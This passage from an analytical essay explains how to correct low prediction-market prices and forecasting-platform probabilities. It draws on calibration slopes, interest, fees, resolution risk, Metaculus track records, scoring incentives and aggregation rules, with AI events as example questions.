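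The number b is the calibration slope. With a slope of 1 and an intercept a of 0, prices match how often events happen. A slope above 1 means that prices sit too close to 50%, so longshots are overpriced and favorites underpriced. The intercept moves all the probabilities up or down together. If it is 0, the corrected probability is

p* = p^b / (p^b + (1 − p)^b).

An 8-cent contract has log-odds of −2.44. Multiplying by a slope of 1.32 gives −3.22, which is a probability of 3.8%. That slope is Le's average for Kalshi prices more than a month before closing, taken over six subjects and four trade sizes. In the last hour before closing, the average slope is 0.99, so prices need almost no correction.

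Slopes also differ between subjects. The last column below applies the slope for prices more than a month from closing to an 8-cent contract, with the intercept set to 0.

| Subject on Kalshi | Last hour | 1–2 days before | 1 week–1 month before | Over a month before | 8 cents becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 1.34 | 1.52 | 1.83 | 1.73 | 1.4% |
| Sports | 1.10 | 1.08 | 1.24 | 1.74 | 1.4% |
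| Crypto | 0.99 | 1.21 | 1.09 | 1.36 | 3.5% |
| Finance | 0.96 | 0.82 | 1.42 | 1.20 | 5.1% |
| Weather | 0.69 | 0.97 | 1.20 | 1.37 | 3.4% |
| Entertainment | 0.81 | 0.84 | 1.11 | 0.96 | 8.7% |

The politics row matters most for AI, since contracts on government actions would fall there. Le doesn't give a slope for technology. On Polymarket, technology launches go into a leftover category that holds 42.5% of the contracts, and Le doesn't analyze that category.

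There are several reasons to doubt that the drastic correction from 8% to 1.4% carries over to AI contracts. The same calculation for political contracts on Polymarket gives a slope of only 1.08 at horizons beyond a month, which turns 8 cents into 6.6%. On Kalshi, the slope also depends on trade size. It is 1.74 for political trades of more than 100 contracts and 1.19 for trades of a single contract. Le couldn't confirm such a gap on Polymarket after accounting for correlation between trades in the same contract.

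Slopes also vary among political contracts. For contracts about the Trump administration, Le's slopes range from 0.54 to 1.64 depending on the time left, while for contracts on governors' elections they range from 1.19 to 4.02. The administration contracts are probably more like a question about a surprise government order. At a slope of 0.54, an 8-cent contract would be underpriced, with a true probability of about 21%. But Le estimates that roughly half of the variation among the slopes comes from estimation error, so an unusually high or low slope is probably partly luck.

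The intercept can also matter. With a slope of 1.73 and a hypothetical intercept of 0.5, the corrected probability is 2.4% instead of 1.4%. Le has published the slope and intercept for all 216 combinations of subject, time and trade size on Kalshi, and any real correction should use those values.

#### Prices at the edge of the fit

Le leaves out prices below 5 cents because a one-cent change there is a very large step in log-odds. That range includes an 8-cent contract but not a 3-cent one. Applying the political slope at 3 cents anyway would reduce 3% to 0.24%, a twelvefold correction based on no trades at that price. Le repeated the analysis with prices down to 1 cent and found about the same overall pattern of slopes. But that check tests whether the same subjects have high slopes, and the true probability for a 3-cent contract could still be far from the curve's estimate.

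Even at 8 cents, the curve's correction may depend more on prices in the middle of the range than on nearby ones. In *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, contracts bought at 35 to 40 cents paid out 5.86 points less often than their prices implied, and those bought at 60 to 65 cents paid out 7.28 points more often. A slope of about 1.5 or 1.6 would produce errors of that size, and it would correct a price of 8 cents to a probability of 2% to 2.5%. But the actual payout rate near 8 cents was within about half a point of the price.

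On Polymarket as a whole, then, a slope that fits the middle of the scale would lower longshot prices far too much. Those results combine all subjects and all times to closing, so they don't refute Le's slope for political contracts on Kalshi. But they are a good reason to look for direct evidence from cheap contracts before accepting a fourfold or fivefold correction.

### Weather contracts near and far from the deadline

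Le's weather slopes rise from 0.69 in the last hour before closing to 1.37 more than a month ahead. If the formula holds, the same 8-cent price would imply a probability of about 16% shortly before closing and 3.4% a month or more ahead. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* examines this change in more detail, using 21,697 contracts on the daily maximum temperature in ten cities. Each contract covers one temperature range, and exactly one range wins each day.

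Longshots in these markets were slightly overpriced 30 to 48 hours before the day's peak temperature, by about 0.9 points at 48 hours. The error then shrank, and longshots were slightly underpriced between 9 and 3 hours before the peak. Contracts at 75 to 95 cents had a much larger error. They were overpriced by about 10 points six hours before the peak, whereas the usual bias is to underprice favorites.

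The study also tested whether a correction learned from past prices would improve later ones. It fitted a flexible curve to data from December to May and applied it to July. The corrected forecasts scored slightly better on three measures, but none of the improvements was statistically significant. Betting against longshots 30 to 48 hours ahead was also unsuccessful. Of 11,924 simulated bets on No in July, 97.8% won, but together the bets lost 0.13% before fees because each win earned little and each loss cost a lot.

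One test month for one kind of contract is limited evidence, but it shows that a bias measured in one period may be too small to be worth correcting in the next. The timing may also differ for AI events. Temperature forecasts improve steadily as the peak approaches, so traders have good reason to abandon most of the cheap contracts in the final hours, but the public may learn nothing new about a sudden AI event until it happens.

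### One 8-cent contract under every method

Multiplying a contract's price by one plus the average return estimates how often the contract pays out. A loss of 18.91% means that buyers got back about 81 cents per dollar. If the loss is the same at every price below 10 cents, an 8-cent Yes contract on a sudden AI event pays out 8 × 0.81, or about 6.5% of the time.

| Method | Corrected probability |
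|---|---|
| Polymarket, each event equal | 8.3% |
| Polymarket, error at that price, each contract equal | 7.5% to 8% |
| Polymarket Politics, each contract equal | 6.7% |
| Slope of 1.08 (Polymarket politics, over a month) | 6.6% |
| Kalshi line, last ten days | 6.5% |
| Polymarket Tech, pooled | 6.5% |
| Polymarket Tech, each contract equal | 6.3% |
| Polymarket Politics, pooled | 4.3% |
| Slope of 1.32 (Kalshi average, over a month) | 3.8% |
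| Slope of 1.73 (Kalshi politics, over a month) | 1.4% |

Six of the ten methods give a figure between 6% and 8%. Most of these six use overlapping Polymarket data, so they aren't independent, but the group includes evidence from both exchanges.

Part of the remaining disagreement comes from when the prices were taken. The line from Bürgi and colleagues uses prices from the last ten days, while the slopes of 1.32 and 1.73 are for prices more than a month from closing. Le finds that prices in most subjects are more compressed that far from closing. An 8-cent price could therefore imply a true probability of 6.5% in a contract's last week and less than that several months earlier.

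But time to closing can't be the whole explanation. For Kalshi political contracts between one day and one week from closing, Le's slopes of 1.52 and 1.83 correct an 8-cent price to 2.4% and 1.1%. The line that Bürgi and colleagues fitted to Kalshi political contracts over almost the same period before closing gives 6.3%, about 2.6 times the first figure and more than five times the second.

Some of this gap probably comes from weighting. Bürgi and colleagues count each daily price once, so lightly traded contracts matter as much as heavily traded ones. Le's slopes give more weight to heavily traded contracts, and in political markets large trades were made at more distorted prices. When Le counted each trade equally, the political slopes fell by 0.33 on average. If the slope beyond a month fell by that much, the corrected probability would be about 3% instead of 1.4%. Returns for Politics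 on Polymarket differ in the same direction, at 4.3% when pooled and 6.7% when weighted by contract.

The rest may come from the shape of the curve, since a straight line and a logistic curve can give similar results for prices near 50 cents but very different ones at 8 cents. The omitted intercept could also account for some of it.

### Choosing a correction

For an ordinary AI contract that closes within a few weeks, the most defensible correction is to cut the price by about a fifth, which turns a price of 8 cents into a probability of about 6.5%. The Tech returns and the Kalshi line both support a cut of about this size, and neither requires a curve fitted to prices far from 8 cents. The evidence doesn't rule out a correction close to zero, so leaving the price alone is not a serious mistake.

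A contract with several months left needs a somewhat larger cut, especially on Kalshi. A reader who can't decide between 6.5% and the 3.8% from the average long-range slope can take a weighted average, which is about 5% with equal weights. The two methods measure the same bias in different ways, so applying one correction after the other would subtract it twice.

The pooled return is the better guide for contracts that attract a lot of money because it gives them the most weight. That puts the estimate for a famous political contract closer to 4% than to 6.5%. The 1.4% figure is best reserved as a lower limit for heavily traded political contracts on Kalshi with more than a month to run. Using it for a chief executive's departure or a technical breakthrough would apply a large correction derived from elections to a different kind of event.

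Event weighting is most useful to someone who holds or tests many longshots across the platform and doesn't want a few events with dozens of contracts to determine the result. It doesn't justify raising the price of a single AI contract from 8% to 8.3%.

Below 5 cents, the methods give different probabilities. For a 2-cent contract, the pooled Tech return gives 1.6%, the slope of 1.32 gives 0.6%, and the Kalshi line gives 0.3%. Among Polymarket contracts under 10 cents, every price range from 4 cents upward is overpriced, while below 4 cents the error switches between overpricing and underpricing from one range to the next. A reader with a 2-cent price can reasonably treat it as a probability anywhere from 0.3% to 2%, and has reason to doubt any formula that gives a narrower range.

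## Allowing for interest, fees and thin trading in cheap contracts

Polymarket has a contract that pays $1 if Jesus Christ returns before 2027. *Why is "Will Jesus Christ return" a Polymarket bet?* (Parry, 2026) reports that Yes traded between 1 and 4 cents for most of the year and that total trading had passed $70 million by December. Hardly any of these traders can have believed in a 3% chance. *When Derivatives Distort The Odds On Polymarket, Fake News Follows* (Edelstein, 2026) quotes the economist Rajiv Sethi, who wrote that most of them understood the likelihood to be "precisely zero".

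A contract's price can be higher than every trader's estimate of the event's probability. The causes include interest, fees and the rules for settling disputes, which a reader can look up for a particular AI contract.

### How interest keeps a cheap contract too expensive

Suppose cash earns 4% a year somewhere safe, and a trader is certain an event won't happen within a year. A No contract will pay this trader $1 in twelve months, so it is worth buying only at 96.2 cents ($1/1.04) or less. The prices of Yes and No add up to about $1, so if nobody will pay more than 96.2 cents for No, Yes can stay at 3.8 cents.

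A few people buying Yes, as a joke or for some other reason, can hold the price up at 3.8 cents because the people who would normally bet against them can earn more from interest. Without those buyers, interest would not raise the price to that level.

The same reasoning works for events that might happen. Let q be the chance on which all traders agree, and R the return on cash until the deadline. No is then worth (1 − q)/(1 + R) today and Yes is worth q/(1 + R). These add up to less than $1, which leaves a gap. Nobody gains by trading against a Yes price anywhere from

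q/(1 + R) to (q + R)/(1 + R).

Turned around, a price p is compatible with any shared belief from p(1 + R) − R to p(1 + R).

| Time left, with cash earning 4% a year | Highest Yes price for an impossible event | Beliefs compatible with 8 cents |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 3.8 cents | 4.3% to 8.3% |
| 6 months | 1.9 cents | 6.2% to 8.2% |
| 3 months | 1.0 cent | 7.1% to 8.1% |
| 1 month | 0.3 cents | 7.7% to 8.0% |

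The effect of interest nearly vanishes by the last month, so it can't explain the Kalshi results from the last ten days of trading. Ten days of interest at 4% comes to about a tenth of a cent per contract, but the line fitted by Bürgi and colleagues implies that 8-cent contracts are overpriced by about 1.5 cents. Interest fits an older result better. Bürgi and colleagues report that Page and Clemen, studying the exchange InTrade, found longshots overpriced well before closing but no significant errors near the end.

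Some traders want a return above 4% because they could put the money into other bets. In June 2024, Polymarket gave the Democrats a 6.5% chance of winning Kentucky. *Will Jesus Christ return in an election year*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, puts the chance at about 1%. Traders were passing up a fairly safe return of about 16% a year, apparently to keep cash free for other bets. If traders require 16%, a Yes contract on an impossible event can trade as high as 13.8 cents a year before it resolves.

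The essay explains the Jesus contract by saying that Yes buyers are betting that No holders will want cash later. Someone who paid 97 cents for No may sell it for 95 to bet on an election, and a Yes holder who paid 3 cents can then sell at 5, making a profit without believing the event will happen.

Traders can also have a reason to move the price themselves. In early 2026, Polymarket opened a second contract on whether the price of the Jesus contract would be above 5 cents on February 17. By Edelstein's account, people who had bet on Yes in the second contract started buying Yes in the first, and its price went from about 2.5 cents to 4.7 cents on February 10. Gizmodo's *Checking in on Polymarket* (2026) quotes a user who called the second contract "100% manipulation". With Yes at 4.7 cents, a No bet would have returned about 5.6% a year, so for a while the price was higher than a 4% interest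 rate could justify.

A contract on a near-impossible event can still help in judging other contracts on the same platform with the same deadline. If it trades at 2.5 cents on an ordinary day, buyers of No pay 97.5 cents and accept a return of 100/97.5. If an 8-cent AI contract offers buyers of No the same expected return, the true chance of the event is 1 − 92/97.5, or about 5.6%. This check is rough because jokes and manipulation may raise the price of one contract more than the other.

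### Which platforms pay interest

Kalshi pays 3.50% a year on cash and on open positions, which it values at the last traded price. The rate can change, and was 4.05% when Kalshi introduced the payments in October 2024. Only eligible users in the United States with an average balance of at least $250 receive them.

When the exchange pays 3.50% interest and traders could earn 4% elsewhere, a buyer of No gives up only half a percentage point a year. The most that a trader who is certain of No will pay rises from 96.2 cents to about 99.5, so the highest Yes price that lost interest can explain falls to about half a cent. A 3-cent Yes price on Kalshi with a year to run therefore needs another explanation, at least if enough of the traders who could correct it qualify for the interest.

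Polymarket pays 4.00% interest, but only on thirteen selected events, all about elections, national leaders or a ceasefire in Ukraine. The full interest calculation therefore applies to any AI contract unless Polymarket adds it to the list.

Quantcha's *How the Seahawks Exposed Polymarket's Long-Term Problem* compares the two exchanges' prices on the Seattle Seahawks winning the next Super Bowl, about nine months away. Yes cost 10.5 cents on Polymarket, which paid no interest on the position, and 8.5 cents on Kalshi. If the true probability was 8.5%, buying No on Polymarket would have returned about 2.2% on average over the nine months, less than the 3% from holding cash at 4% a year. Buying every No contract on offer there would have taken only $30,000. Quantcha sells trading tools and this is a single example, but the price gap is about the size that lost interest would allow.

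### Fees, price steps and the spread

During the period Bürgi and colleagues studied, anyone who accepted an offer on Kalshi paid a fee of 0.07 × P × (1 − P) dollars per contract at price P, with the total rounded up to the next cent. Since April 2025, Kalshi has also charged the people who post offers. At 8 cents, the formula gives about half a cent, whichever side the trader takes. Someone who buys No at 92 cents then profits on average only if the true chance is below 7.5%, so the fee can leave Yes half a cent too high. Polymarket charges no fees on some contracts, including those on geopolitical and world events, according to its *Referral program*.

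The smallest price step matters most for the cheapest contracts. All the Kalshi trades in that study were at whole cents from 1 to 99, so a contract on a one-in-a-thousand event could not trade below 1 cent, ten times the price its probability implies. Some Polymarket contracts trade in steps of a tenth of a cent.

A wide spread gives traders less reason to correct a price. If the best bid for Yes is 2 cents and the best offer is 6, a trader who puts the probability at 3% can't expect to profit by accepting either. The bid may also be poor evidence of what anyone believes. Polymarket's *Liquidity Rewards* describes daily payments to traders who post orders near the midpoint. When the midpoint is below 10 cents, according to a comment under the LessWrong essay, they have to post both bids and offers to qualify. A trader may therefore bid for Yes on an event they consider impossible, to collect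 the payment.

### Betting on the ruling

A contract pays according to the ruling on whether the event happened, and that ruling can be wrong. If the chance of a wrong ruling is e whether or not the event happens, a contract that pays $1 on an event with probability q is worth q(1 − e) + (1 − q)e dollars before interest. When q and e are both 1%, the contract is worth about 2 cents, twice what it would be worth if rulings were always correct.

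Nobody has a good figure for e on Polymarket. One commenter on the LessWrong essay reports wrong rulings on at least 5% of contracts in their own experience, while another guesses that the rate is much less than 3%. The essay's author doubts that the risk of a wrong ruling explains the Jesus contract's price, since Polymarket would lose too much reputation by letting such a ruling stand. Rulings on less absurd events are easier to dispute. EconoTimes' *Polymarket Puts Bitcoin (BTC) Contract on Satoshi Wallets Into Final Review* reports that in December 2026 a contract on activity in wallets attributed to Bitcoin's inventor was still unsettled after two proposed Yes rulings were challenged.

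AI contracts often depend on vague words, such as "release" or "step down". A chief executive who takes medical leave for three months may or may not have stepped down, so the price includes the chance that someone rules such a case a Yes.

### The small reward for correcting 3 cents to 1

If an event has a 1% chance of happening within a year and Yes trades at 3 cents, a trader who buys 10,000 No contracts at 97 cents spends $9,700 and expects to make $200. The same money would earn $388 at 4% interest with no risk, while the bet has a 1% chance of losing everything. Even if the exchange paid full interest, the expected gain on top of that interest would be only 2.1%, with a standard deviation of about 10%. The supply of No contracts at 97 cents is also limited, and the next ones may cost 98 cents, which would halve the expected gain per contract.

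Bürgi and colleagues give similar reasons why the bias survives on Kalshi. Even among the busiest tenth of contracts, total trading averaged only about $526,000, which is little for a professional investor. Makers gained an average of 2.6% on contracts priced at 50 cents or more, with a standard deviation of 33%. Traders may also have been unaware of the bias, in which case it may shrink now that researchers have published it.

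### Why people overpay in the first place

These costs can keep a longshot overpriced, but they don't explain why people buy it. In 2010, the economists Erik Snowberg and Justin Wolfers framed the main dispute as whether bettors like risk, knowingly accepting a poor average return for a small chance of a large payout, or overestimate small chances.

If a taste for risk sustains the bias, some people should buy longshots repeatedly and bear much of the loss. *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* tests this by ranking Polymarket accounts by how heavily they had favored longshots over the previous six months, after adjusting for their other trading habits. The top tenth made 26.6% of the next month's longshot purchases by value, so some people do buy longshots repeatedly. But they lost 21.96% on those purchases, compared with 20.33% for everyone else, and their share of the losses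 was slightly below their share of the spending. This counts against a fixed group of gamblers as the cause, but it doesn't rule out a mild taste for long odds that many people indulge occasionally.

People may also knowingly overpay because they want insurance. *Market Probabilities are NOT Real Probabilities* describes investors who buy election contracts to offset possible losses on their shares. An employee with most of their savings in an AI company's stock might likewise pay 8 cents for a contract on a government order that would hurt the company, even if they think the order is only 5% likely. This motive is probably stronger for AI disasters than for most events in the trading records.

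The case for misjudgment is strongest on Kalshi. Bürgi and colleagues built a model in which traders disagree and their average belief is some fraction of the way from the true probability to 50%. The model fits best when that fraction is between 6% and 12%. At 9%, an event with a true chance of 4% gets an average belief of about 8%. If the fraction is zero, traders still disagree but are right on average. The model then predicts that makers earn their best returns on cheap contracts, but makers actually lost money on them.

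Polymarket fits this account less well. Its errors were much smaller below 10 cents than toward the middle of the scale, and sports longshots made money. If people generally overestimated small chances, the errors should be large at low prices and appear in every subject. Inexperience doesn't fully explain the longshot losses either, because the most experienced fifth of accounts still lost about 22%, compared with 38% and 44% for the two least experienced fifths.

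Differences in belief can also move a price away from the average belief, but Manski's model doesn't predict which way. His range of p² to 2p − p² is centered on p, so it allows longshots to be too cheap as easily as too expensive. Marco Ottaviani and Peter Norman Sørensen's model does predict that longshots will be too expensive. In racetrack-style betting, the odds depend only on how the money divides between the horses. If many bettors have separate private information, that division is stronger evidence for the favorite than the odds reflect. The bias should therefore grow with the number of informed bettors. On Polymarket, longshots lost 28.72% in the quarter of the data with the most earlier trading and between 4% and 7% in the rest. That fits the prediction, though heavily traded contracts also differ in subject, and Polymarket doesn't set prices the way a racetrack does.

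Another proposed cause is the Kelly criterion, a rule for choosing bet sizes that maximizes the long-run growth of a bettor's wealth. Following it is equivalent to having the logarithmic utility that Wolfers and Zitzewitz assumed. Under that assumption the price equals the average belief, so the rule shouldn't create a bias by itself. *Market Probabilities are NOT Real Probabilities* claims that it does, using an example in which two traders with equal wealth put the probability at 80% and 40%, and the price settles at 66.7 cents instead of 60. But the calculation has the traders spend equal amounts of money, while a market has to match equal numbers of Yes and No contracts. If each trader has $100, each would spend $40 at 66.7 cents, which buys 60 Yes contracts but 120 No contracts. The numbers match only at 60 cents. The essay's formula would also overprice favorites, which is the reverse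 of the usual bias.

The Polymarket study also weakens the case that trading costs fully explain the bias. Longshots lost money in contracts with no reported fee, by 5.20% with each contract weighted equally and by 20.78% when pooled, although the interval for the pooled figure includes zero. Losses were larger in events where traders can share collateral than in other events, at 7.80% against 5.94% by contract and 25.76% against 9.79% pooled. They should have been smaller if tied-up cash were the main obstacle to selling overpriced longshots, because sharing collateral reduces the cash traders need. In a three-way election, creating a Yes and a No for every candidate normally takes $3, but with shared collateral $1 is enough to create a Yes for each of the three. Because the comparison is between different events, it doesn't show that sharing collateral makes the bias worse.

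One study's results fit the idea that people buy longshots to resell them. It followed a set of longshot purchases made through posted bids. A day later, the contracts were trading 6.62% above what the buyers had paid, but by resolution the same purchases had lost 36.27%. A trader can apparently pay too much given the event's probability and still pay less than the next day's price, though these buyers may not have been able to sell at that price.

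### Checking a cheap AI contract

None of these theories gives a correction for a single contract, but the costs set limits. The table applies the costs one at a time to a price of 8 cents.

| What to check | Warning sign | Effect on an 8-cent estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Many months left | The true chance could be as low as 4.3% with a year left, but only 7.7% with a month left |
| Interest | None on this contract | The deadline figures apply in full; if the platform pays 3.5%, the one-year figure rises from 4.3% to about 7.5% |
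| Volume | Very little trading | The estimate is less certain in both directions |
| Spread | Bid of 4 cents, offer of 12 | Treat the price as 4% to 12% and ignore the midpoint |
| Resolution wording | Vague terms that could lead to a wrong Yes | If 2% of rulings are wrong, the chance of the event itself is about 6.3% |

Heavily traded contracts can still be mispriced. The Jesus contract had reached $45 million in trading by March 2026, according to Fortune's *Betting on 5 minute swings on bitcoin price* (2026). On Kalshi, contracts with a closing price of 8 cents had about a 5.9% chance of paying out in the least traded fifth of contracts and 6.6% in the most traded fifth. On Polymarket, the most traded contracts had the worst longshot losses.

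Strict wording has the opposite effect from vague wording. If a contract counts only an executive's formal resignation, its price doesn't include the chance that the executive loses power in some other way.

These adjustments overlap with the corrections from past returns, because past prices already included some of the same costs. For an 8-cent Polymarket contract that has a year left and pays no interest, the earlier estimate of about 5% is already near the bottom of the range that lost interest could explain, so subtracting interest again would double-count it. On Kalshi, interest explains very little of the price, and the reason to go below 7.5% is the trading record. A 3-cent price on Polymarket with a year left is compatible with any probability from zero to about 3%, so the safest reading is "probably no more than 3%".

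## Reading low probabilities on forecasting platforms

Metaculus forecasters don't stake money, so lost interest and trading fees can't keep a 3% forecast too high. Nor do they make forecasts as insurance or to resell them. A low forecast can still be wrong because of how people word questions and how the platform scores and combines the answers.

### Track records below 10%

To interpret an 8% forecast, a reader would ideally check how many earlier questions had forecasts near 8% and how many of those resolved Yes. Published analyses mostly provide average scores or a line fitted to forecasts of all probabilities, and they seldom include the number of questions with forecasts below 10%.

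An early exception is Metaculus' *Analysis of 20,000 predictions*, which sorted forecasts on the first 48 questions to resolve into bands that included 1–5% and 5–10%. Unlikely events happened about as often as forecast, while likely ones happened less often than forecast. That is mildly reassuring, but the check covered only the better forecasters and counted predictions instead of questions, so hundreds of forecasts in a low band could come from a few questions. However, a comment under *Is there any information on how well-calibrated the community predictions are* mentions strong overconfidence below 20%, which would mean unlikely events happened more often than forecast.

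The best recent data come from *Time preference effects in forecasting* (Hoga and Lehmann, 2026). Hoga and Lehmann hand-sorted 2,005 yes-or-no Metaculus questions whose answers had to be known by August 2024. One group of questions resolves on a fixed date, such as which party controls the US Senate after an election. Another asks whether something will happen at any time before a deadline, such as Emmanuel Macron dissolving the French National Assembly before his term ends. Nearly all questions about sudden AI events are of this "any time" kind.

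| | Fixed date | Any time before a deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | 775 | 798 |
| Average forecast | 38% | 37% |
| Questions that resolved Yes | 30.8% | 25.8% |
| Share of 25% forecasts that came true | 23.2% | 17.1% |

The last row uses forecasts by 202 active users. Hoga and Lehmann also fitted straight lines to each user's forecasts, adjusting for differences in topic. For any-time questions, the average line is

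frequency of Yes = −0.041 + 0.94 × forecast.

The fitted line for any-time questions turns an 8% forecast into 3.4%, and the line for fixed-date questions gives almost the same figure. But both lines give negative probabilities for forecasts below about 4%. A simpler version, fitted to all the forecasts at once without the adjustments, gives a slightly negative probability even at 8% for any-time questions. These lines depend mostly on forecasts between 20% and 80%, so they are a poor guide to how often events with very low forecasts happen.

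The 25% forecasts are a safer starting point because they need no fitted line. On any-time questions, the odds of Yes were about 38% lower than those forecasts implied. Lowering the odds by the same proportion turns 8% into about 5%, and 3% into just under 2%. I would use those figures for an ordinary any-time question on Metaculus, but they assume that the error at 25% also applies at lower probabilities. They also come from individual forecasts, while the site displays a median.

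Little of this evidence comes from AI questions, which account for 2% of the fixed-date forecasts and 3% of the any-time forecasts in Hoga and Lehmann's data. *Exploring Metaculus's AI track record* analyzes 64 yes-or-no AI questions. The community's average Brier score on them was about 0.21, not much better than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time. About half of the 50% confidence intervals for the true frequencies included perfect calibration, as expected if the crowd were well calibrated. But 64 questions are too few to test the crowd's forecasts below 10%.

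Metaculus' score across all subjects is much better, though the published figures differ. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions* quoted an overall Brier score of 0.126, but a reader noticed that the site's track record page later showed 0.092 for what should have been roughly the same questions. AI questions have also drawn smaller crowds. According to *An examination of Metaculus' resolved AI predictions*, the typical AI question had 12 forecasts a quarter of the way through its life, compared with 39 for the typical non-AI question.

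There is even less evidence about low probabilities on Manifold and Good Judgment Open. A reader can apply the Metaculus correction to Good Judgment Open, since people there also state probabilities directly. On Manifold, the number of traders is the first thing to check, because an average correction can't fix a price set by two small bets.

### Why so many questions resolve No

Dubrawski quotes a rough count by Anthony Aguirre, a founder of Metaculus, in which about 30% of the site's yes-or-no questions had historically resolved Yes. The share varies over time, and Aguirre counted 54% in a later period of about four months.

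In Hoga and Lehmann's data, the average forecast was 7 percentage points above the frequency of Yes on fixed-date questions and 11 points above it on any-time questions. These gaps are the evidence of an error, since a 30% rate is not an error if forecasters expect it.

Some of the gap probably starts with how people write questions. They tend to ask about a dramatic event in the news and to word the question so that Yes means the event happens. They might ask "Will the chief executive resign?" but seldom "Will nothing change?" Then they add detail so that the question can be resolved clearly, and each added condition can lower the chance of Yes. Suppose a lab has a 40% chance of finishing a model this year, a 60% chance of releasing it by December if it does, and an 80% chance that the release then meets the question's definition of "public". The chance of Yes is only about 19%. Metaculus'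 analysis suggests that the added detail may still make the scenario more vivid and so seem more likely, an error psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

Hoga and Lehmann propose a different cause, which is impatience. Metaculus awards points soon after a question resolves. On an any-time question, a forecaster who was right to expect the event can collect early, but one who was right to doubt it must wait for the deadline. Someone who values early points more will therefore gain by forecasting too high. If all the chance of Yes lies early and the forecaster values early points 1 + r times as much as late ones, the best forecast to enter has odds of

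(1 + r) × the true odds.

This holds for both the Brier score and the logarithmic score. For a rare event, the distortion is small unless r is large. If r is 10%, a forecaster who believes the probability is 2% should enter 2.2%.

Impatience would have to be extreme to explain the whole effect. Hoga and Lehmann estimate that forecasters gave about 79% to any-time events that happened 70% of the time. By the formula, r would have to be 61% to explain that gap, even though half of the forecasts were made less than 118 days ahead. People probably also overestimate how often things happen.

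Hoga and Lehmann doubt that a mental bias is responsible, because forecasts were too low in a small set of questions that ask whether something will *not* happen. That result is evidence against a habit of saying yes. But people who overestimate the chance that a war will start also underestimate the chance that it won't, so the result fits a tendency to expect too much change just as well as it fits impatience.

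*Predicting replicability* (2021) pooled four projects in which scientists forecast whether published findings would hold up when someone repeated the study. Their forecasts averaged about ten percentage points above the actual success rate, in both prediction markets and surveys, though they had little reason for impatience. Successful replications are not sudden events, so the size of that error doesn't transfer to AI, but the error does show that trading alone doesn't remove excessive belief in Yes.

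### Telling this apart from the favorite-longshot bias

Overestimating events and the favorite-longshot bias both make an 8% forecast too high. They differ at high probabilities, where the favorite-longshot bias makes forecasts too low.

| Forecast that an event will happen | If people overestimate events | If people overprice whichever side is cheap |
|---|---|---|
| 8% | Too high | Too high |
| 92% | Too high | Too low |

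High forecasts on Metaculus seem to overestimate how often events happen. In the 2016 check, events rated likely happened less often than forecast, and in Hoga and Lehmann's data, any-time events never reached a frequency of 90%, however high the forecast. Kalshi may have some of this error and some bias toward cheap contracts, since Bürgi and colleagues found in 2025 that Yes was overpriced there at much higher prices than that bias would explain.

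The correction should apply to the probability of the rare event, whether the event corresponds to Yes or No. If a Metaculus question asks whether a chief executive will still be in the job in December and the forecast is 92%, the implied chance of a departure is 8%, and the evidence from reversed questions suggests lowering it. Marking down every Yes would raise it instead. Readers also shouldn't add a market correction for longshots to the platform correction, because the observed shortfall of Yes outcomes already reflects every cause.

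### How scoring rewards distort small probabilities

*Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* proves that the scoring rule on Good Judgment Open was improper, meaning that a forecaster with correct beliefs could expect a better score by entering a different probability, in some cases a much higher one.

Early closing can produce an effect of that size. Suppose a platform scores each day's forecast, averages the scores over the days the question was open, and closes the question as soon as the event happens. A 100-day question has a true chance of 2%, spread evenly over the days. The first day's forecast makes up a hundredth of the final score if the event never happens, but a tenth if it happens on day 10. On average, the first forecast counts 5.2 times as much when the answer is Yes, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by entering 5.2 times the true odds, which is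 a probability of about 9.6%. This incentive fades as the question ages, and by day 50 the factor is down to 1.4.

Rewards based on average scores also discourage people from correcting low-probability forecasts. Suppose the crowd says 5% and a forecaster knows that the event is impossible. *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* puts the gain from entering 0% at 0.00125 on the relative Brier score, while good forecasters tend to beat the crowd by at least 0.05 on average. Entering 0% would therefore lower their average, so they do better by skipping the question, which leaves the crowd's forecast at 5%.

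Prizes for rank can push small probabilities up or down. Suppose fifty rivals all enter the correct probability of 2% in a tournament with one question and one prize. A newcomer who also enters 2% shares the prize with them, but one who enters 1% wins it outright if the event doesn't happen, which is 98% of the time. This incentive to go lower is weaker in a tournament with many questions, where a forecaster who is far behind near the end may instead enter 30% on an unlikely event, since only a surprise would let them win.

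When a platform rewards people for answering many questions, they can gain by copying the crowd. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, a co-author who ranked in Metaculus' top 50 judged that a new user could reach the top 100 within a few months by always entering the community median. People who forecast that way rarely update their forecasts, so old numbers stay in the aggregate.

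Stale forecasts distort the median most on any-time questions, where the right probability falls as the deadline approaches. If most of the weight belongs to people who entered 12% in January, the median in December can still be 12%, even if the right figure has dropped to about 1%. Metaculus gives recent forecasts more weight, which helps on questions where people update often. On a question with a dozen forecasters, a 6% may be out of date, so it is worth checking when the last few people updated.

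Limits on how low a forecast can go also raise small probabilities. Metaculus doesn't accept 0% or 100%, as niplav notes in *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*. If a platform's minimum is 1%, anyone who thinks the probability is 0.01% has to overstate it a hundredfold. Many automated forecasters have similar limits because *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of forecasting bots, recommends capping extreme answers. A cap protects a bot from a very bad logarithmic score, but it makes the bot's lowest number nearly useless as an estimate of a very rare event.

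### How the aggregation rule moves the tail

Suppose five people estimate the probability of a surprise government order against an AI lab at 0.1%, 0.5%, 1%, 5% and 20%. The mean is 5.3% and the median is 1%.

A common alternative is the geometric mean of odds. It converts each probability p to odds, p/(1 − p), multiplies the five odds together, takes the fifth root and converts the result back to a probability. Here the mean odds are about 0.0146, which is a probability of about 1.4%.

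Some aggregators then extremize the result, which means moving it away from 50% by multiplying its log-odds by a number greater than 1. This is the formula used earlier to correct prices with a calibration slope. The table uses a factor of 1.5 as an illustration. Its last two columns show how the result changes, without extremizing, if one forecaster enters a different number.

| Rule | Result | Extremized | Lowest forecast is 0.001% | Highest forecast is 2% |
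|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 5.3% | 1.3% | 5.3% | 1.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% | 0.18% | 0.58% | 0.88% |
| Median | 1.0% | 0.10% | 1.0% | 1.0% |

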